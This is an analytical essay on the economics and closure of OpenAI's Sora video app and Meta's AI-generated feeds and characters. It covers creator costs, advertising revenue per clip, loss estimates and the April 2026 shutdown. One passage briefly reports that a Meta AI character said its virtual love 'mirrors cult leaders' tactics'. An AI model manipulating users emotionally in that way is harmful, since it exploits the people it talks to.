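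These are forecasts by well-informed people, but none of these people measured whether Sora made viewers more doubtful of real video. Measuring that would take surveys or experiments from before and after the launch, and Sora's effect would be hard to separate from that of Veo, Kling and other video generators. OpenAI did not withdraw the model when Public Citizen asked. When it closed the app the following April, the clips people had downloaded were still on other platforms.

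## What generated feeds do to social media, and who pays for them

In late December 2024, nine months before Vibes and Sora, the Meta executive Connor Hayes told the Financial Times that the company would fill Facebook and Instagram with AI characters. They would "exist on our platforms, kind of in the same way that accounts do", with biographies, profile pictures and posts, according to 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook*. People who went looking for these characters found leftovers from an older experiment that 404 Media called a colossal failure. Ma (2025) reported in *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them* that one of them wrote that its virtual love "mirrors cult leaders' tactics". Meta deleted the old profiles after the backlash.

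### Automating the social part

In January 2025, Herrman wrote about Meta's plan for AI characters. He argued that platforms had already automated much of what was social about them, starting when they replaced friends' posts with recommendations. On this view, the characters were less of a break with the past than they seemed. Someone whose feed already consists of strangers chosen by software may not lose much company if some of those strangers are AI characters.

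There is decent evidence for the first step. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said AI recommendations supplied about 30% of the posts in the Facebook feed, according to 404 Media. That is a lot for a site people joined to keep up with friends, though most posts still reached people in other ways.

A fully generated feed looks like the next step in automating social media. Recommendation software came to choose the posts, the AI characters were supposed to run some of the accounts, and in Vibes and Sora a model makes every video. This is an inference, since Herrman's column came out long before either app.

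It fits Vibes better than Sora, where cameos put friends back into the feed, though in generated scenes. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport thought Sora removed the "last vestiges of human agency" from TikTok's model. This seems wrong about the people making the videos. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman said that "30-something percent" of active users were creating in the first few days. Typing a prompt is less work than filming a dance, but that share is still far higher than the old rule that about 1% of users create would predict.

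Altman was asked whether Sora was a social or an entertainment product. He said it was mostly entertainment, though people shared memes in small groups more than he had expected. He thought economic incentives had pulled all the social networks towards entertainment, and that messaging was "the new social".

Herrman describes commercial platforms more harshly, as marketplaces "masquerading as communities". His earlier column about Meta, quoted in Language Log's *Yay Newfriend again*, ran under the line "The company is putting chatbots everywhere so you don't go anywhere". A platform earns money when people stay, because it sells their attention to advertisers. Users supply most of the content that attracts that attention, and they do it without pay.

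A generated feed is a bit like a supermarket's own brand. The platform no longer depends on creators, who might leave for a rival or ask for a larger share of the revenue, but it has to pay for the videos itself, as OpenAI did with Sora.

### The cost of a clip

TikTok's users put their own money and time into making videos. They buy the phone, learn the dance and spend the afternoon on it. TikTok stores the video and shows it to people, and each additional viewer costs the company almost nothing. On Sora, OpenAI paid for the computing used to generate every clip, including the ones nobody watched.

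Herrman noted that Sora was expensive, and Read developed the point into a fuller argument in October 2025. Read began with why OpenAI would be tempted to build its own feed and sell advertising on it. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, which put it close to Facebook in size, but nearly all of them paid nothing. OpenAI expected about $12.7 billion in revenue that year, while Meta had brought in $164 billion the year before. People were also using OpenAI's tools to make slop for other companies' feeds.

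Read argued that social platforms grow easily because their users bear the expense of making content, whereas OpenAI has to pay to generate Sora's videos. He thought it would be a long time before generating a video became as cheap as hosting one. OpenAI also couldn't save money by steering people towards watching, because Sora's success over Vibes suggested that people came to make videos. Its costs would therefore rise as people enjoyed the app more. Read thought Sora might one day look like a failed attempt to become the next Meta, "rebuffed by the economic logic of the tech itself."

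Altman saw the same problem. Three days after the launch, he wrote that OpenAI would "have to somehow make money for video generation" because people were making far more videos than expected, many of them for very small audiences. A few days later, he told Stratechery that he could imagine some good advertising for Sora, but that no ad model could cover the cost of people making funny memes for their three friends, so some users would have to pay.

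Herrman's claim about slop also has a financial implication, though he may not have intended it. A clip that mostly interests its maker and the maker's friends has too few viewers to cover its cost.

### How many ads would pay for one video?

OpenAI's prices for developers give a rough idea of the sums involved. In October 2025 it began letting other companies build Sora 2 into their products, at $0.10 per second of video for the standard version, so a ten-second clip cost a developer $1. Advertisers usually pay by the thousand showings, at rates that vary widely by country and audience. At an illustrative rate of $5 per thousand, each showing would earn half a cent, and the clip would need 200 showings to bring in $1.

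A list price may include a profit, or the company may be selling at a loss to attract customers, so the price doesn't show what a video costs to make. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* cites an estimate by Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, that a ten-second clip cost OpenAI about $1.30. It also reports that app users who had run out of free videos could buy ten more for about $4.

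| Figure for one clip | Amount | Ad showings needed at $5 per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an extra clip in the app | about $0.40 | 80 |
| List price for developers | $1.00 | 200 |
| Analyst's estimate of OpenAI's cost | $1.30 | 260 |

If Mathivanan's estimate was right, OpenAI was losing money even on the clips it sold. But the app's ordinary videos were small and may have been cheaper to make, and his estimate may have been too high.

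The average video had to reach two hundred showings, because OpenAI had to pay for the unpopular videos as well. A popular video of Jake Paul would get that many quickly, but the average is limited by how long people spend watching.

In early December the typical user spent 13 minutes a day on Sora, enough time to watch at most 78 ten-second clips in full. If an ad followed every fifth clip, the user would see 15 ads and OpenAI would earn 7.5 cents, which would pay for three-quarters of a second of new video at the list price.

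The assumed advertising rate is not absurdly low. About 3.35 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps each day at the end of 2024, so its $164 billion in revenue that year comes to about 13 cents per person per day. Even Meta, which is extremely good at selling advertising, would need about a week of revenue from the average user to cover the cost of one Sora clip at $1.

Whether the feed makes money depends heavily on how many users create videos. If 30% of daily users make one clip each, the cost is 30 cents per user, four times what the advertising brings in. If only 1% do, the cost falls to one cent and the feed makes money. Thompson and Altman were both delighted that so many of Sora's users were making videos, but this made the app hard to support with ads. A generated feed would be a much better business if nearly everyone just watched, as Meta seems to have expected people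 to do on Vibes.

These economics push generated feeds towards the kind of platform Herrman described in January 2025, where the user's friends have less and less to do. Cheaper computing would weaken that pressure. In the example where 30% of users create videos, the cost of generation would have to fall to about a quarter for advertising to cover it, which could plausibly happen within a few years. Read may have been too pessimistic about that. But OpenAI would also have had to keep people from using the savings to make more, longer and sharper videos.

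OpenAI first tried charging users. At the end of October, free users could make 30 videos a day. Futurism noted that Bill Peebles, who led Sora, admitted that the economics were unsustainable and warned that the company would eventually have to cut the free allowance. The later limit of about five videos a day suggests that it did.

Few people paid, and 40 cents is a lot to pay for a joke video that three friends will see once. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026) puts the app's total revenue at $1.4 million, and another published figure is $2.1 million. The lower figure may just be older. Neither is likely to include much of what people paid for ChatGPT subscriptions, some of which came with extra Sora videos.

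### The closure

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was "saying goodbye to the Sora app". Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the app as an attempt to capture attention and potentially advertising dollars. OpenAI closed the app and website on 26 April and set 24 September as the end of the service for developers, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The Decoder reported that the company told people to export their videos because it would permanently delete their data after the final deadlines.

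Giving developers five extra months makes sense because they had built products on the model and paid for every second of video they generated, while most of the app's users paid nothing.

OpenAI gave two reasons for shutting down the Sora app, focus and computing capacity. A spokesperson told CBS News that the decision came "as we focus and compute demand grows" (*OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*). The Sora researchers would keep working on simulations of the physical world to help with robotics. Such simulations had been OpenAI's larger purpose for video models when the app launched.

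The statement did not mention that people were losing interest, though the Wall Street Journal did when it broke the news. Falling use and scarce computing are compatible explanations. Growth can justify giving an app more chips, but Sora had stopped growing months earlier.

Axios reported that all the leading AI companies were short of processing power and that OpenAI, under pressure from Anthropic and Google, was putting enterprise products ahead of experiments. OpenAI had just finished initial development of its next family of models, known internally as Spud. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI wanted the computing power for coding tools and business customers, a strategy much like Anthropic's.

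According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, the Sora team had proposed another option, training a new model to make videos inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI rejected this because training would cost so much. By then the better version of Sora 2 ranked only 19th on a text-to-video ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google, so OpenAI would have had to spend heavily just to catch up. Before the launch, OpenAI had also considered putting Sora in ChatGPT, but Altman told Stratechery that this might have made people wonder whether to keep telling ChatGPT about their deepest problems.

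When chips are scarce, running Sora uses computing that OpenAI could put to other uses. If a coding customer would pay more for the same hour of computing, the company has a reason to close a video app even if the app breaks even. Read had predicted that the cost of generation could make the advertising model unworkable. His prediction is only partly confirmed, because OpenAI closed Sora before properly testing advertising. Still, Sora lost out to other uses of the chips because every clip required computing, which was his central point.

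### One million dollars a day, or fifteen?

Published figures for Sora's cost differ by a factor of fifteen. In autumn 2025, Forbes estimated the cost at roughly $15 million a day, or $5 billion a year, according to Futurism. After the app closed, reports such as No Film School's *OpenAI’s Sora Was Reportedly Losing Around $1 Million Per Day* said it had been losing around $1 million a day with fewer than 500,000 users.

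The $15 million figure is a running cost and the $1 million figure is a loss, but Sora earned so little that this difference matters much less than the number of videos. At Mathivanan's $1.30 per clip, $15 million pays for about 11.5 million clips a day, or eleven or twelve for each of the around one million users Sora had at its peak. A keen user with 30 free videos a day could make that many in October, but the average user almost certainly did not. At the same price, $1 million pays for about 770,000 clips, or about one and a half for each of 500,000 users. This is close to what someone could make in 13 minutes a day, given the wait for each video.

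The lower figure is therefore more believable for most of the app's life. The higher one may have been roughly right for a few days of early enthusiasm, if at all. PetaPixel nevertheless stated in March 2026 that Sora "cost $15 million a day to run", as if the autumn estimate were a fact about the whole period.

A loss of $1 million a day also makes OpenAI's explanation more credible. Futurism reported that the company lost $12 billion in one quarter of 2025. Sora would have added about $90 million a quarter, less than 1% of that. OpenAI could easily have kept covering Sora's losses if it believed in the app, but more chips were harder to find.

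### Altman's account, and a possible return

Discussing Sora on the podcast *Relentless* in July 2026, Altman said he had made himself use TikTok to learn how it worked while OpenAI was building the app. At first he was sure that ten minutes before bed would do no harm, but he deleted TikTok after scrolling for an hour one night and three hours one Saturday afternoon. Constantin (2026) tells the story in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, and the headline also includes the claim that OpenAI "killed Sora for the same reason".

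Altman's reported explanation does not support that. According to the article's own summary, OpenAI shut Sora down because it used too much computing. *奥特曼也逃不过刷TikTok上瘾，Sora背后最抓马的一段来了* (闻乐 and 文婷, 2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gives a similar account of the interview. It reports that OpenAI made progress with coding agents, AI systems that write software with little supervision, and stopped projects it had liked, including Sora, to concentrate its computing, staff and attention. This agrees with what the company said in March, but it is the chief executive's account of his own decision, given four months later, and it is more flattering than saying that users got bored.

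The TikTok anecdote is also awkward for OpenAI because Altman was studying an app he found too absorbing in order to build one that was supposed to avoid that fault. Sora's users spent so little time on it that overuse was hardly a risk.

After the closure, The Information reported on talks about reviving Sora for film-makers. The newsletter counted the app among the server-intensive "side projects" that OpenAI had cut while xAI and Google carried on with video.

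Film-makers would be better customers than people sending memes to three friends. A studio can pay for each clip out of a production budget, and it may show the finished scene to millions of people. A dollar for ten seconds is far less than a film crew costs, even if the director throws away fifty attempts. OpenAI would not need a feed or advertising for this, and it would no longer have to pay for clips that users make as jokes. But it annoyed the film industry when it launched the app, and it surprised Disney again when it abandoned their agreement. It would also need a better model than the one that ranked 19th in the spring.
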